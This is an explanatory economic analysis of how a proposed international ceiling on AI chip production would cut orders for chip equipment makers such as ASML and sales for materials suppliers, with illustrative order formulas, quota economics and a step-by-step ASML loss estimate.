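# How a cap on AI chip output would hurt chip equipment makers and materials suppliers, and whether they could be compensated

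## Who supplies the chip factories, and what a ceiling on AI chips would be

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors for training and running AI models. Nvidia, a California company that owns no chip factories, designs most of them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them and depends on machines and materials from a small group of suppliers, most of which are Dutch, Japanese or American. The largest machine suppliers are ASML, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research and KLA.

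Several groups of researchers who think advanced AI could end in catastrophe have proposed slowing its development by limiting how many AI chips the world makes. An output ceiling is a binding international limit on how many AI chips, or how much AI computing power, manufacturers may produce each year. No such ceiling appears to be in force. Under a ceiling, chipmakers would have little reason to keep building factories for AI, and the companies that equip those factories would lose income. Those equipment companies would probably get no share of the higher chip prices.

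### From blank wafer to finished package

A chip starts as a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon that is 300 millimetres across in modern factories. The wafer goes to a chip factory, called a fab, where the air has to be cleaner than in an operating theatre because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. The machines that process the wafer are called wafer fab equipment. They build the chip up layer by layer, and most layers go through roughly the same cycle.

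A deposition machine lays a thin film on the wafer, often by letting gases react at its surface. A coating machine, usually from Tokyo Electron, spreads a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist over the film. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the resist. Older chips and the coarser layers of new ones are made with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The finest layers of the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML makes EUV machines, with optics from the German firm Zeiss. After exposure, a developer washes part of the resist away, an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film underneath, and other machines clean and polish the surface. KLA's instruments check for defects between steps. The wafer repeats this cycle dozens of times over several months.

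TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS. Very few of its plants make AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that most AI chips were made on TSMC's five-nanometre process, which they thought only two or three plants could run. The newest designs, such as Nvidia's Vera Rubin, have since moved to the three-nanometre process.

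An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a vertical stack of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can move between them quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in their own fabs, using much the same kinds of machines as those used to make processors. HBM takes up more factory space than ordinary working memory because each gigabyte requires three to four times as many wafers, according to CNAS.

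Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, with a method called CoWoS. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), no alternative offers comparable scale or yield. The finished unit sits on a substrate, a miniature circuit board whose insulating layers come mostly from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company.

| Step | Main sellers of machines | Main sellers of materials |
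|---|---|---|
| Blank wafer | (wafer makers supply the fab) | Shin-Etsu Chemical, SUMCO, GlobalWafers, Siltronic, SK Siltron |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | Gases and other chemicals: Linde, Air Liquide, Nippon Sanso, Merck KGaA |
| Resist coating and developing | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Photoresists: JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical, Fujifilm |
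| Lithography | ASML (EUV and DUV); Nikon, Canon (DUV) | Blanks for the pattern masks: Hoya, AGC |
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | Etching gases: Resonac and others |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials, Lasertec | |
| Packaging and testing | Disco, Besi, Advantest, Teradyne | Insulating film: Ajinomoto; substrates: Ibiden, Unimicron |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabs needed for AI chips below 20, while *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) refers to dozens. Both cite the same 2024 study. Inspectors could cover either number, which is the practical reason people who want to control AI keep focusing on the factories.

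### Who gains from a shortage

Four groups of companies have benefited from the AI boom, and a ceiling on AI chips would affect them differently. Chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, and Google with its partner Broadcom) own the chip designs. Chip manufacturers (TSMC and the three memory companies) own the factories. Equipment makers sell the machines used in those factories, and materials suppliers sell what the machines use up.

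An example with invented numbers shows how a cap could raise chip sellers' profits. Buyers want 15 million accelerators a year at $30,000 each, and each costs $10,000 to make, so the sellers earn a profit of $300 billion. A treaty then limits production to 10 million, and buyers bid the price up to, say, $45,000. The sellers lose $100 billion of profit on the 5 million chips they no longer make, but they gain $15,000 on each of the rest, or $150 billion, so their profit rises to $350 billion. That $150 billion is scarcity rent, the extra profit that a seller earns because a limit on supply raises the price. Whether the gain outweighs the loss in a real case depends on how far the price would rise, and nobody has observed that for a treaty limit on chips.

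The 2026 shortage gives some indication of who would profit from a cap, though it comes from a lack of factories rather than a rule. CNAS reports that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, costs more than it did several years ago, although computing normally gets cheaper every year. Some prices for DRAM, the standard working memory, rose by more than 600 percent in 2025, so the memory companies evidently charge as much as buyers will pay. TSMC has been more restrained. It reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at a lower price, as insurance against a collapse in AI demand. A manufacturer whose capacity is scarce may therefore still leave much of the extra profit from scarcity to the chip designers it works for.

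Under a ceiling, the scarce resource would be permission to produce. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments allocate quotas to their domestic manufacturers. If the quotas were free, TSMC and the memory companies would hold a valuable right, and Nvidia would bargain for part of its value, since TSMC cannot sell Nvidia's designs to anyone else. If a government auctioned the quotas, it could keep most of the rent. How much of the rent designers and manufacturers would collect, if any, therefore depends on the design of the treaty.

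Equipment makers are in a much worse position, because they mostly sell additional capacity. In an ordinary shortage, they benefit from high chip prices after a delay, when chipmakers expand. TSMC and the memory companies spent less on new plant in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, ran short, and are now investing heavily, which means orders for ASML and Applied Materials. An output ceiling would keep chip prices high but bar chipmakers from expanding in response. Even ASML's monopoly on EUV machines would be little help, because customers would pay much less for a machine they weren't allowed to use.

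Two sources of income would still cushion equipment makers. One is the backlog, the orders they have accepted but not yet delivered, although customers may try to cancel or postpone them. The other is the installed base, the machines already in customers' fabs, which bring in service and upgrade income for as long as the fabs run. ASML might even try to capture some of the manufacturers' rent by raising its service prices, since nobody else can maintain an EUV machine properly. Long contracts and the need to stay on good terms with a handful of customers probably limit how much it could raise them.

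Materials suppliers fall between the two. A fab buys wafers, resist and gas for every batch it processes, whether or not it is expanding. A ceiling at the present level of output would therefore keep suppliers' AI sales roughly flat, without the growth they had planned for, while a deep cut would reduce those sales roughly in proportion. Suppliers would not earn scarcity rent either, because a fixed number of chips needs a fixed amount of photoresist and they would have spare capacity.

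A ceiling on AI chips alone would not remove demand from phones, cars and ordinary servers, which use many of the same machines and materials. If AI companies stopped competing for memory wafers, memory makers could shift some of that capacity back to phones and laptops. That would help people who buy those devices, but it would hurt suppliers hoping to equip another memory fab.

### What the proposals would limit

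Limits on chip production are a minority idea even among people who want strict international control of AI. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals and found production caps in only two, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues (Koopmanschap among them) and one by Scher and colleagues. Most of the others call for tracking chips or monitoring how their owners use them, neither of which has to reduce equipment makers' orders.

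The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues comes closest to a plain ceiling. Governments would first define a high-performance AI chip, based on its computing density, memory bandwidth or test results. They would then divide an agreed output into national quotas and license manufacturers to fill them. The proposal is modelled on OPEC's coordination of oil production and the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances. A manufacturer that exceeded its quota could lose its licence or its access to lithography machines. Governments could adjust the quotas as risk, demand and stockpiles changed. Quotas at or below what existing fabs can make would stop expansion for AI, while quotas well above that level would not affect equipment orders for years.

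The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) restricts AI chips less than the machines that make them. New AI chips could still leave the factory if inspectors tracked them from fabrication to an approved data centre. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The stated aim is to allow replacement of worn-out chips and modest expansion for approved uses, while preventing a stockpile that would let a country quit the treaty and race ahead. Expansion would be very slow under such a limit, but the council could decline to impose one.

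The same draft treats equipment more strictly than chips. Sales of AI chips between member countries are presumed approved, but each sale of equipment for making them needs consensus in the Executive Council. ASML would need the consent of both the United States and China to sell TSMC such a machine, and the Netherlands would have no vote. Scher and colleagues argue that a chip is useful for a few years, whereas a factory can produce chips for many. Members could freely trade equipment for other advanced chips, but the same etching machine can serve both purposes, and the draft leaves the list separating the two kinds of equipment to a future annex. The draft would also restrict research into better ways of making AI-relevant chips, which takes up a large part of equipment makers' research budgets, so the treaty could hurt these companies even before the council set any cap.

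Barnett and colleagues, also at MIRI, list possible measures rather than proposing a plan. These include inspections to confirm that a fab makes no more than a set number of chips, restrictions on equipment such as EUV machines and on materials such as silicon wafers, and the verifiable shutdown of particular fabs. They judge that shutting down a fab, or spotting the construction of a new one, faces no technological hurdle, but that inspecting a working fab to check its output and controlling its inputs would take significant further effort.

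That difference helps explain the most drastic option in their paper, a "Chip Production Moratorium", which would set the output ceiling at zero. Rival states would only have to confirm that nobody was making new cutting-edge AI chips. Fab expansion for AI and AI work in existing fabs would both end, so materials suppliers would lose sales too, and equipment makers would earn less from servicing idle machines. Chip manufacturers would have no new AI chips on which to earn a scarcity rent.

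In 2026 David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, went further and argued for dismantling existing advanced AI chips and the factories that build them, with government buyouts for the companies. This is the worst of the proposals for equipment makers, because the machines already installed in those factories would be dismantled too.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by contrast, describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in July 2026. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, outlines the plan's chip rules. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with governments and submit to inspection, and AI companies would work under a common ceiling on computing power that rises over time. The essay's guess is that the rules would add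 a few percent to chip prices.

The ceiling in Plan A limits how much computing power AI developers may use, but it does not freeze chip manufacturing. Commenters on the plan's announcement understood it to deliberately suppress progress in algorithms and let most of the improvement come from more computing power, which means more data centres and more chips. Chip factories would keep expanding, and equipment makers might do rather well. One commenter preferred a variant that heavily restricts the supply of computing power, and guessed that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. That variant would hurt equipment makers. Plan A has one provision that could affect chip factories. If production of phones and laptops were heading for about twice its present level, governments might introduce tradable production limits for consumer hardware or require chips that cannot train AI.

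On 18 November 2026 the AI Futures Project followed with *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which it calls "a concrete proposal for pacing the frontier". Reallocation ordinarily means moving existing computing power from one use to another without changing chip output. But the title and that one-line description do not rule out a production limit as well, so the proposal might still reduce equipment orders.

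The unit used to measure a ceiling would matter nearly as much as its level. A limit on the number of chips would encourage manufacturers to make each chip larger and more powerful, which would require newer machines and more memory. A limit on total computing power would reduce demand for equipment as chips improved. If next year's design delivered twice the computing power per wafer, manufacturers would reach the same ceiling with half the wafers, and an industry that started with just enough fabs would end up with too many. The MIRI draft measures data centres in "H100-equivalents", a unit of computing capacity, but it words the annual limit as production of AI chips, so the council would have to work out which measure is meant.

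No government is known to have endorsed an output ceiling by December 2026, though this is inferred from the fact that the proposals' supporters mention no endorsement, not from a survey of official statements. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. In Plan A's scenario, the idea stays outside respectable politics until 2028 or 2029. Governments do use export controls, which forbid selling listed goods abroad or require a licence to do so. The MATCH Act, a US bill of 2026, would press allied countries to match American limits on chip equipment sales to China. Such controls close one market to ASML or Tokyo Electron but let them sell to fabs elsewhere, whereas an output ceiling would take away those other sales too.

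## How a ceiling on chip output turns into lost equipment orders

If governments froze AI chip production at its present level, chipmakers could sell as many AI chips next year as this year, but equipment makers might lose around three-quarters of their AI orders, because chipmakers buy most new machines to increase output.

Spending on machines depends on how fast output grows, while spending on materials depends on how large output is. Economists call this the accelerator principle, and *Business Acceleration and the Law of Demand* (Clark, 1917) gave an early statement of it. A bakery with ten ovens might replace one each year as it wears out. If sales rise by 10 percent, the bakery needs an eleventh oven and buys two that year, so its oven orders double. If sales then hold steady at the higher level, it goes back to buying about one oven a year, although it is selling more bread than ever.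 Its flour purchases rise by 10 percent and stay there.

Older equipment industries have had such swings for decades. Anderson, Fine and colleagues (1995), in *Upstream Volatility in the Supply Chain*, compared American GDP, which usually changes by 2 or 3 percent a year, with orders for machine tools (powered machines that cut or shape metal), which can change by more than 50 percent. In 1992, when several countries were in recession at once, world machine tool production had its worst year since 1963, falling by 19 percent. Unlike a recession, a ceiling on chip output might be permanent.

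### The order formula

A rough formula for a chipmaker's equipment orders in one year is:

orders = (growth + replacement + technology upgrades) × capacity

Growth is the percentage by which the chipmaker expands its capacity that year. Replacement covers machines that wear out. Technology upgrades are the machines a fab needs to move to a newer process without processing more wafers. Capacity is what the existing fabs can produce, and orders are measured in the same units.

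This illustration, which is not an estimate, assumes that AI chip capacity is 100 and that chipmakers order equipment equal to 30 percent of capacity for growth, 3 percent for replacement and 7 percent for upgrades, or 40 in total. If a ceiling stops growth, only the orders for replacement and upgrades remain, and AI equipment orders fall to 10, a cut of 75 percent. If AI accounts for 40 percent of all equipment orders, orders across the industry fall by 30 percent (75 percent of 40 percent). Materials sales follow output, so they stay at 100 instead of rising to 130.

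The share of AI orders lost is growth divided by the sum of the three rates. With growth of 20 percent, orders would fall by 67 percent, and with growth of 50 percent, by 83 percent. Orders would also fall under a ceiling that rises slowly. If governments let AI output grow by 10 percent a year instead of 30, orders would halve, from 40 to 20, even though chip production would still reach a new high every year.

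The loss is larger when measured against what equipment makers had expected. If capacity grew 30 percent a year, orders would grow at the same rate, from 40 to 52 to about 68. Under a freeze, they would be 10 each year. Orders over the three years would total 30 units instead of about 160, a loss of 81 percent.

Equipment makers' forecasts offer a rough check on the formula's inputs. EconoTimes' *KLA's 2027 Outlook Places the Wafer-Equipment Market Above $200 Billion* (2026) reports that KLA expects the market to grow from the mid-$150 billions in 2026 to above $200 billion in 2027. Applied Materials expects demand to rise by more than 30 percent in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand* (2026). If the formula's three percentages hold steady, orders grow at the same rate as capacity, so a 30 percent rise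 in spending would fit 30 percent growth in capacity. But the match may be a coincidence, because the forecasts cover equipment for all chips and orders run ahead of capacity in the middle of a boom.

The 7 percent for upgrades has some indirect support. MarketBeat's *Applied Materials Sees No AI Spending Slowdown* quotes Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, as expecting the company's revenue per wafer start (each wafer a fab begins to process) to rise by about 30 percent as customers move from three-nanometre processes to two and then 1.4. For DRAM, he expects a rise of about 40 percent from a change in the layout of the memory cells. If the move in logic chips took four years, the 30 percent rise would come to about 7 percent a year. Converting an old line could cost more or less than that, because the figure is for Applied's revenue on a newer line and Applied sells only some of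 the machines.

A replacement rate of 3 percent implies that machines last more than 30 years, which is probably longer than they really last. At 5 percent, equipment orders would still fall by 71 percent, so the choice of rate matters little.

The 40 percent AI share matters much more, and no company publishes it. Applied Materials' *Logic Master Class* (2026) describes an older expectation that a third of equipment spending would go to the most advanced logic chips and a sixth to DRAM, together half the market. Dickerson says that these two categories and advanced packaging account for 80 percent of the additional spending. If the half share still held in 2026 and 80 percent of the growth from about $155 billion to $200 billion went to these categories, their share would reach about 57 percent in 2027. AI would then have to account for 70 percent of that spending to make up 40 percent of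 the whole market.

A 40 percent share seems possible. CNAS reports that AI already accounts for most DRAM demand, and according to Quartr's *Applied Materials (AMAT) Bernstein 42nd Annual Strategic Decisions Conference summary*, Applied Materials expected data centres to overtake smartphones in wafer starts the following year. But data centres also use many chips that no treaty would class as AI accelerators, so the true share could be well below 40 percent. If it were 30 percent, a freeze would cut total orders by 22.5 percent.

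### How low the ceiling is set

A ceiling below present output would leave some of the machines that make AI chips idle, and chipmakers could use them to make other chips instead of buying new machines. Equipment makers would then lose some non-AI orders too.

In the illustration, AI orders are 40 out of 100, which leaves 60 for all other chips. Suppose 10 of those 60 are for new capacity and the rest for replacement and upgrades. A ceiling at 70 percent of current AI output idles 30 units of capacity. If other chips need 10 more units a year and can use the same tools, the idle machines cover three years of that growth.

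| Ceiling on AI chips | AI equipment orders | Other equipment orders | All equipment orders | AI materials sales a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (30 percent growth) | 40 | 60 | 100 | 130 |
| Rises 10 percent a year | 20 | 60 | 80 | 110 |
| Present output | 10 | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| 70 percent of present output | 7 | 50 for three years | 57 | 70 |
| Zero | 0 | 50 for ten years | 50 | 0 |

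Equipment makers lose 30 units of orders if chip output stops growing, and only 20 more if it halts completely, as under the moratorium that Barnett and colleagues describe. Materials suppliers lose far more from going to a complete halt than from the end of growth. Offering equipment makers a mild ceiling instead of a harsh one is therefore a smaller concession than it seems, unless the mild ceiling lets output grow.

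The figure of 57 may be slightly too high. A chipmaker with 30 idle units could strip them for parts or use them to replace worn-out machines, and then it wouldn't order replacements for several years either.

All of this depends on whether other chips can use the idle tools. For logic chips, the evidence that they can is fairly good. CNAS explains that AI companies expanded their production for years by outbidding smartphone companies for slots on TSMC's lines, so the same lines can evidently make both. Phone companies could take back any slots the AI companies had to give up. TSMC has been running its three-nanometre lines at or above 100 percent of planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance, so it would want to use the first few free slots to catch up on that maintenance.

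Other customers may not be able to use all the freed capacity soon. If data centres use about as many wafers as smartphones, a 30 percent cut in AI output would free enough capacity for nearly 30 percent more phone chips, and phone companies could take years to want that many. The freed lines may also be a generation too old. TSMC has sold out its two-nanometre capacity through 2028, and a customer who needs two-nanometre chips cannot use an idle three-nanometre line until TSMC buys machines to convert it. Applied's customers are already repurposing existing fabs in this way, according to Quartr's *Applied Materials (AMAT) J.P. Morgan 54th Annual Global Technology, Media and Communications* summary. Some of the lost orders for new capacity would therefore come back as upgrade orders.

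Idle AI capacity would probably hurt equipment makers most in memory. Memory companies could switch most of their HBM machines back to ordinary DRAM, and each gigabyte of HBM given up would make room for three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory. Since AI accounts for more than half of DRAM demand, a 30 percent cut in purchases for AI would free at least 15 percent of the whole market. There would be buyers for some of it. Industry analysts cited by CNAS expected the memory shortage to shrink the PC market by 11 percent and the smartphone market by 13 percent in 2026, so many people are presumably waiting for cheaper devices. The rest would probably create a glut. Past gluts have helped reduce the number of significant memory producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three, and the survivors would be quick to stop ordering equipment.

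The assumption that idle lines would switch to other products mostly fails for advanced packaging. TSMC's CoWoS packaging method has little use in phones and cars at present prices, so idle CoWoS lines would tend to stay idle, as would much of the equipment for stacking HBM. Companies that sell packaging machines would lose their AI orders and have few other customers to turn to. But the idle lines would not displace orders for any other kind of machine.

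The three-year figure therefore seems about right for logic, too short for memory once people have replaced their phones and laptops, and irrelevant to packaging.

### What the ceiling counts

The illustration so far treats the ceiling as a limit on wafers. The numbers would change a good deal if the ceiling limited finished chips or total computing power instead.

Under a limit on wafers, a chipmaker can earn more only by making more valuable chips from each wafer, so it keeps paying for newer processes. Upgrade orders would continue, and might even rise above 7. A limit on the number of chips would reduce equipment orders even less, because each chip could still use more silicon. If designers used 10 percent more silicon per chip every year, fabs would need 10 percent more wafer capacity each year to make the same number of chips, and AI equipment orders would be 20 instead of 10.

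A limit on total computing power has the opposite effect. If better designs and processes yielded 20 percent more computing power per wafer each year, the fabs would need 83 units of capacity to reach the ceiling after one year, 69 after two and 58 after three. By then 42 units would stand idle, more than under a wafer ceiling at 70 percent of present output, even though the computing ceiling had not changed. Chipmakers would still have some reason to upgrade, since data centres pay more for chips that use less electricity, but much less reason than under a limit on wafers.

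Equipment makers also sell upgrades that make a fab faster without improving its chips. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) describes packages that let existing lithography machines process more wafers per hour, and a new EUV model that will handle 260 an hour instead of 230. Demand for these is strong because fabs are short of capacity, but a fab already at its wafer ceiling has no use for the extra speed.

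The argument that a limit on quantity pushes sellers towards better products goes back to a 1979 paper by the economist Rodney Falvey. *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81* (Feenstra 1984) gives a version with two goods, illustrated here with invented chip prices. A basic chip costs $10,000 to make and a better one costs $30,000, and both sell at cost. A 50 percent tax would raise the prices to $15,000 and $45,000. The better chip would still cost three times as much, so buyers would have no reason to switch. A quota instead fixes the total number of chips that sellers can sell, so they make whichever type earns more per chip until both earn the same. Both prices therefore rise by the same amount, say $10,000, to $20,000 and $40,000. The better chip now costs only twice as much as the basic one, so more buyers choose it.

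Sellers also have a reason to redesign what they sell. In the model in Feenstra (1993), in *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change*, a firm under a quota keeps adding features up to the point where:

percentage gain in usefulness = added cost ÷ (production cost + value of permission to sell one more unit)

A tighter quota makes more features worth adding to each chip, because it raises the value of permission to sell one more chip. Without a quota, that permission is worth nothing, so a feature that adds $1,000 to a $10,000 chip pays for itself only if it makes the chip at least 10 percent more useful. If the permission is worth $10,000, the chip and the permission together come to $20,000, and the same feature needs to add only 5 percent.

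Japanese cars provide the best-known test of Falvey's argument. In May 1981 Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States, to 1.68 million in the first year, and its trade ministry gave each manufacturer a share. The limit applied to the number of cars, not their value. Compact trucks faced a 25 percent tariff instead, which makes them a useful comparison. *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra 1988) found substantial upgrading in the cars and no clear change in the trucks, as the argument would predict. It estimated that the quota cost the United States more than $1,000 per imported car in 1983 and 1984.

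His 1993 paper revised the numbers slightly. Between 1980 and 1985 the price index for Japanese cars rose by 49 percent. An index of their quality, based on features such as weight, horsepower and air conditioning, rose by about 25 percent, so better cars accounted for about half of the price increase. Quality rose by 1.3 percent in 1980, the year before the quota, and by 7.4 percent in 1981. The quota added $434 to the price of a car in 1981 and $1,096 in 1984. Sales also shifted toward expensive models. Total imports fell in 1981, but sales of the Toyota Cressida and the Datsun 810 Maxima, two of the most expensive models, grew faster than those of almost any other.

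Not all of this was due to the quota. By 1985 the quota's effect on prices was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but quality still rose by 3.7 percent. The effect can be much smaller when a product is harder to improve. Boorstein and Feenstra found in *Quality Upgrading and Its Welfare Cost in U.S. Steel Imports 1969-74* that upgrading was only 7.4 percent over the whole period of an agreement that limited steel by weight.

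AI chips are more like cars than steel in this respect, and the incentive to upgrade could be stronger. At its peak, the quota added roughly 15 percent to the price of a Japanese car, while a tight ceiling might add far more to the price of a chip. But chip designers already improve their products about as fast as they can, so a ceiling may lead to little extra upgrading. Toyota could respond to the quota by shipping more of the expensive cars it already made, whereas a better AI chip often needs a new manufacturing process. If a treaty also restricted research into such processes, as MIRI's draft would, upgrade orders would disappear whichever unit the ceiling used.

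Governments might also prefer to limit the total stock of AI chips in use. This would hurt equipment makers much more than a freeze on annual production, which would still let the stock grow every year. A note from RAND, an American research organisation, attributes the volatility of machine tool production to "a double dose of the accelerator principle", because customers use machine tools to make other investment goods. Chip equipment has the same problem. Data centres buy most AI chips to expand, so if they could not expand, they would buy only replacements. Chip production would fall sharply, and fabs would have far more machines than they needed.

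### When the orders would stop

Chipmakers could stop ordering new machines within weeks of a treaty, but equipment makers' revenue would fall later because they would still have a backlog to deliver. That backlog was long in late 2026, when Applied had more than eight quarters of visibility into future orders and ASML was accepting orders for delivery in 2028. EconoTimes' *Lam Projects Wafer-Fabrication Equipment Spending Above $200 Billion in 2027* (2026) and Zacks' *AMAT Q4 Earnings Call Highlights AI Demand and 2027 Growth Outlook* both report that shortages of components and clean-room space were holding back deliveries.

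Suppose that in the illustration equipment makers have a backlog of 80 units, or two years of AI orders, when new orders drop from 40 units a year to 10. If no customer cancels, annual deliveries run at 40, 40, 30 and then 10, so they don't fall to the new order level until the fourth year. If customers cancel half the backlog, deliveries run at 40, 20 and then 10.

Even if customers honour the whole backlog, it protects equipment makers less than it appears to. Of the 80 machines, 60 were meant for growth, and under a ceiling at present output they would have no AI chips to make. If they could make other chips instead, they would cover six years of growth at 10 machines a year. Equipment makers would receive that revenue early but lose later orders.

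Some of the backlog may not be real demand. During the shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, chip buyers placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting enough, and manufacturers that treated those orders as real demand ended up with too much capacity. Some equipment customers are probably doing the same now, since they expect shortages until at least 2028.

Prepayments would discourage cancellation. If a chipmaker has put down a non-refundable $60 million on a $200 million machine, it will take delivery as long as the machine is worth more to it than the remaining $140 million. The contract and the way the treaty worked would determine whether it could get the deposit back. Under a limit on chip output, customers could still buy machines, so one who no longer wanted a machine would have a weak case for a refund. Under MIRI's draft, the United States or China could block the sale itself,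 and the customer would then have a much stronger case. Equipment makers disclose little about such terms. When an analyst asked Dickerson whether customers might prepay for development work, he did not discuss any specific agreements.

Chipmakers would cancel orders most abruptly for half-built fabs. A new fab takes two to four years to build, and the machines go in after the shell and clean room are ready. Halfway through, a chipmaker has already paid for much of the building but can still avoid paying for many of the tools, which usually cost more. It would probably finish a fab that could make phone chips or ordinary memory and abandon one designed around AI packaging. Applied counts more than 100 fab projects in its customers' plans, most of them for new capacity in advanced logic, DRAM and packaging. The volume of cancelled orders would depend heavily on how many of these projects have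 started installing tools when a treaty arrives.

Governments would probably negotiate for a year or more before a ceiling took effect, and chipmakers would act on what they expected. *The Bullwhip* (Leng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which companies far up a supply chain respond to expected future demand because their products take so long to build, and this amplifies the swings they experience. Orders for new fabs could therefore stop well before a ceiling begins, because a chipmaker that expects a ceiling in three years has little reason to start a fab that will open then.

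Orders might rise for machines that could be running before the deadline, because chipmakers would want to stockpile AI chips while they still could. If they expected governments to set quotas in proportion to each company's capacity, they would also want as much capacity as possible when it was counted. The rush would probably start with productivity packages for existing machines, which add output sooner than a new fab can. It could not be very large in present conditions, because customers already want tools sooner than the equipment makers can supply them. The rush would deepen the slump afterwards. If chipmakers brought forward a year's replacements and upgrades, orders in the illustration would be 50 and then zero, instead of 40 and then 10.

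A treaty could remove much of the incentive to rush by basing quotas on production in a year that ended before the talks began. If governments later raised the ceiling, a slow recovery in orders would be harder to prevent. Anderson and colleagues describe manufacturers who stop buying machine tools as soon as they suspect a recession and resume only when they are sure it is over. Chipmakers whose output governments had once capped would want to be very sure before they ordered machines for another fab.

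## Estimating what each equipment maker would lose

If governments froze AI chip production at its late-2026 level, ASML would lose about €10 billion a year in machine sales, or 23 percent of its revenue, under mid-range assumptions. The loss could be anywhere from about €5 billion to €15 billion a year, because nobody, perhaps not even ASML, knows how many of its machines make AI chips.

The procedure is the same for every equipment maker:

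1. Take the firm's latest annual sales forecast, or four times its latest quarter.
2. Subtract service income.
3. Divide the machine sales among leading-edge logic, memory, packaging and older technology.
4. Estimate how much of each is for AI chips.
5. Multiply the AI machine sales by the share of orders that pays for growth, which was 75 percent in the earlier illustration of the order formula.

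The result is a yearly loss, measured against 2026 sales, that begins once the backlog has run out.

### How much of the equipment is for AI

For leading-edge logic, the best clue comes from TSMC. It told investors in January 2026 that AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue. It expected accelerator revenue to grow by more than 50 percent a year until 2029, and total revenue by about 25 percent a year. If accelerator revenue rose from 18 to 28 while total revenue rose from 100 to 125, accelerators would make up less than a quarter of TSMC's sales but 40 percent of its growth. The share of growth matters because chipmakers buy most of their machines to support growth.

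The right number could be higher than 40 percent, because machines ordered in 2026 will make chips in 2027 and 2028, when AI will probably take a larger share. A treaty might also count some data-centre processors that TSMC doesn't call accelerators. The number could be lower because phone companies are paying for much of the move to two-nanometre chips. The estimates here use 30, 50 and 70 percent as the low, middle and high cases.

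The same three figures apply to memory, but for a different reason. AI accounts for most DRAM demand, but that share includes the ordinary memory in AI servers. A narrow treaty would limit only accelerators and the HBM attached to them, and HBM probably uses well under half of all DRAM wafers. However, fewer accelerators would also mean fewer AI servers, which would reduce demand for ordinary memory.

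An AI chip ceiling would not cover flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. But AI data centres buy a lot of it, so the three cases use AI shares of 0, 20 and 40 percent. Machines for older technology are assigned an AI share of zero.

Changes in industry forecasts suggest that the low case is too low. In December 2025 SEMI, the industry's trade association, expected chipmakers to spend about $135 billion on wafer fab equipment in 2027. By October 2026 Lam, like KLA, expected more than $200 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *LRCX Stock Tumbles Overnight Despite Record Profits*. The $65 billion difference is about a third of the new total. If most of it came from AI, AI accounts for around a third of 2027 spending before counting the AI demand already in SEMI's forecast. Some of the increase may just be higher prices.

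### ASML's loss, step by step

In its October results, ASML (2026) reported quarterly sales of €11.7 billion and forecast €44 billion to €45 billion for the year. The calculation starts from the midpoint, €44.5 billion.

ASML (2026) reported in July that service and upgrades for installed machines brought in €2.5 billion in the first quarter and €2.8 billion in the second. They brought in €3.3 billion in the third. If the fourth quarter matches the third, service and upgrades will total about €11.8 billion for the year, which leaves €32.7 billion for machines.

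Logic chipmakers bought 54 percent of ASML's machines by value in the third quarter, and memory companies bought 46 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML doesn't say how much of the logic share is for older technology. China accounted for 23 percent of machine sales that quarter, and on its July call ASML (2026) attributed the growth in its Chinese business mainly to mainstream logic, meaning older chips. But Chinese memory companies buy machines too, so a reasonable guess is that 16 of the 54 points are for older technology.

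| ASML, middle case | 2026 sales | AI share | AI sales | Lost under a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic machines | €12.4bn | 50% | €6.2bn | €4.7bn |
| Memory machines | €15.0bn | 50% | €7.5bn | €5.6bn |
| Older-technology machines | €5.2bn | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Service and upgrades | €11.8bn | not applied | not applied | 0 |
| Total (rounded) | €44.5bn | | €13.7bn | €10.3bn |

In the low case, AI's share is 30 percent and AI capacity would have grown by 20 percent a year without the cap, so two-thirds of AI orders are for added capacity. ASML then loses €5.5 billion, or 12 percent of its sales. In the high case, AI's share is 70 percent and AI capacity would have grown by 50 percent a year, so ASML loses €16 billion, or 36 percent of its sales.

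AI's share affects the estimated loss far more than any other input. Changing it alone from 30 to 70 percent raises the loss from €6.2 billion to €14.4 billion, while changing only the growth rate moves it from €9.2 billion to €11.4 billion. A ten-point error in the older-technology share, in either direction, matters about as much as the growth rate. Finding out what ASML's customers use their machines for would therefore improve the estimate more than refining the replacement rates.

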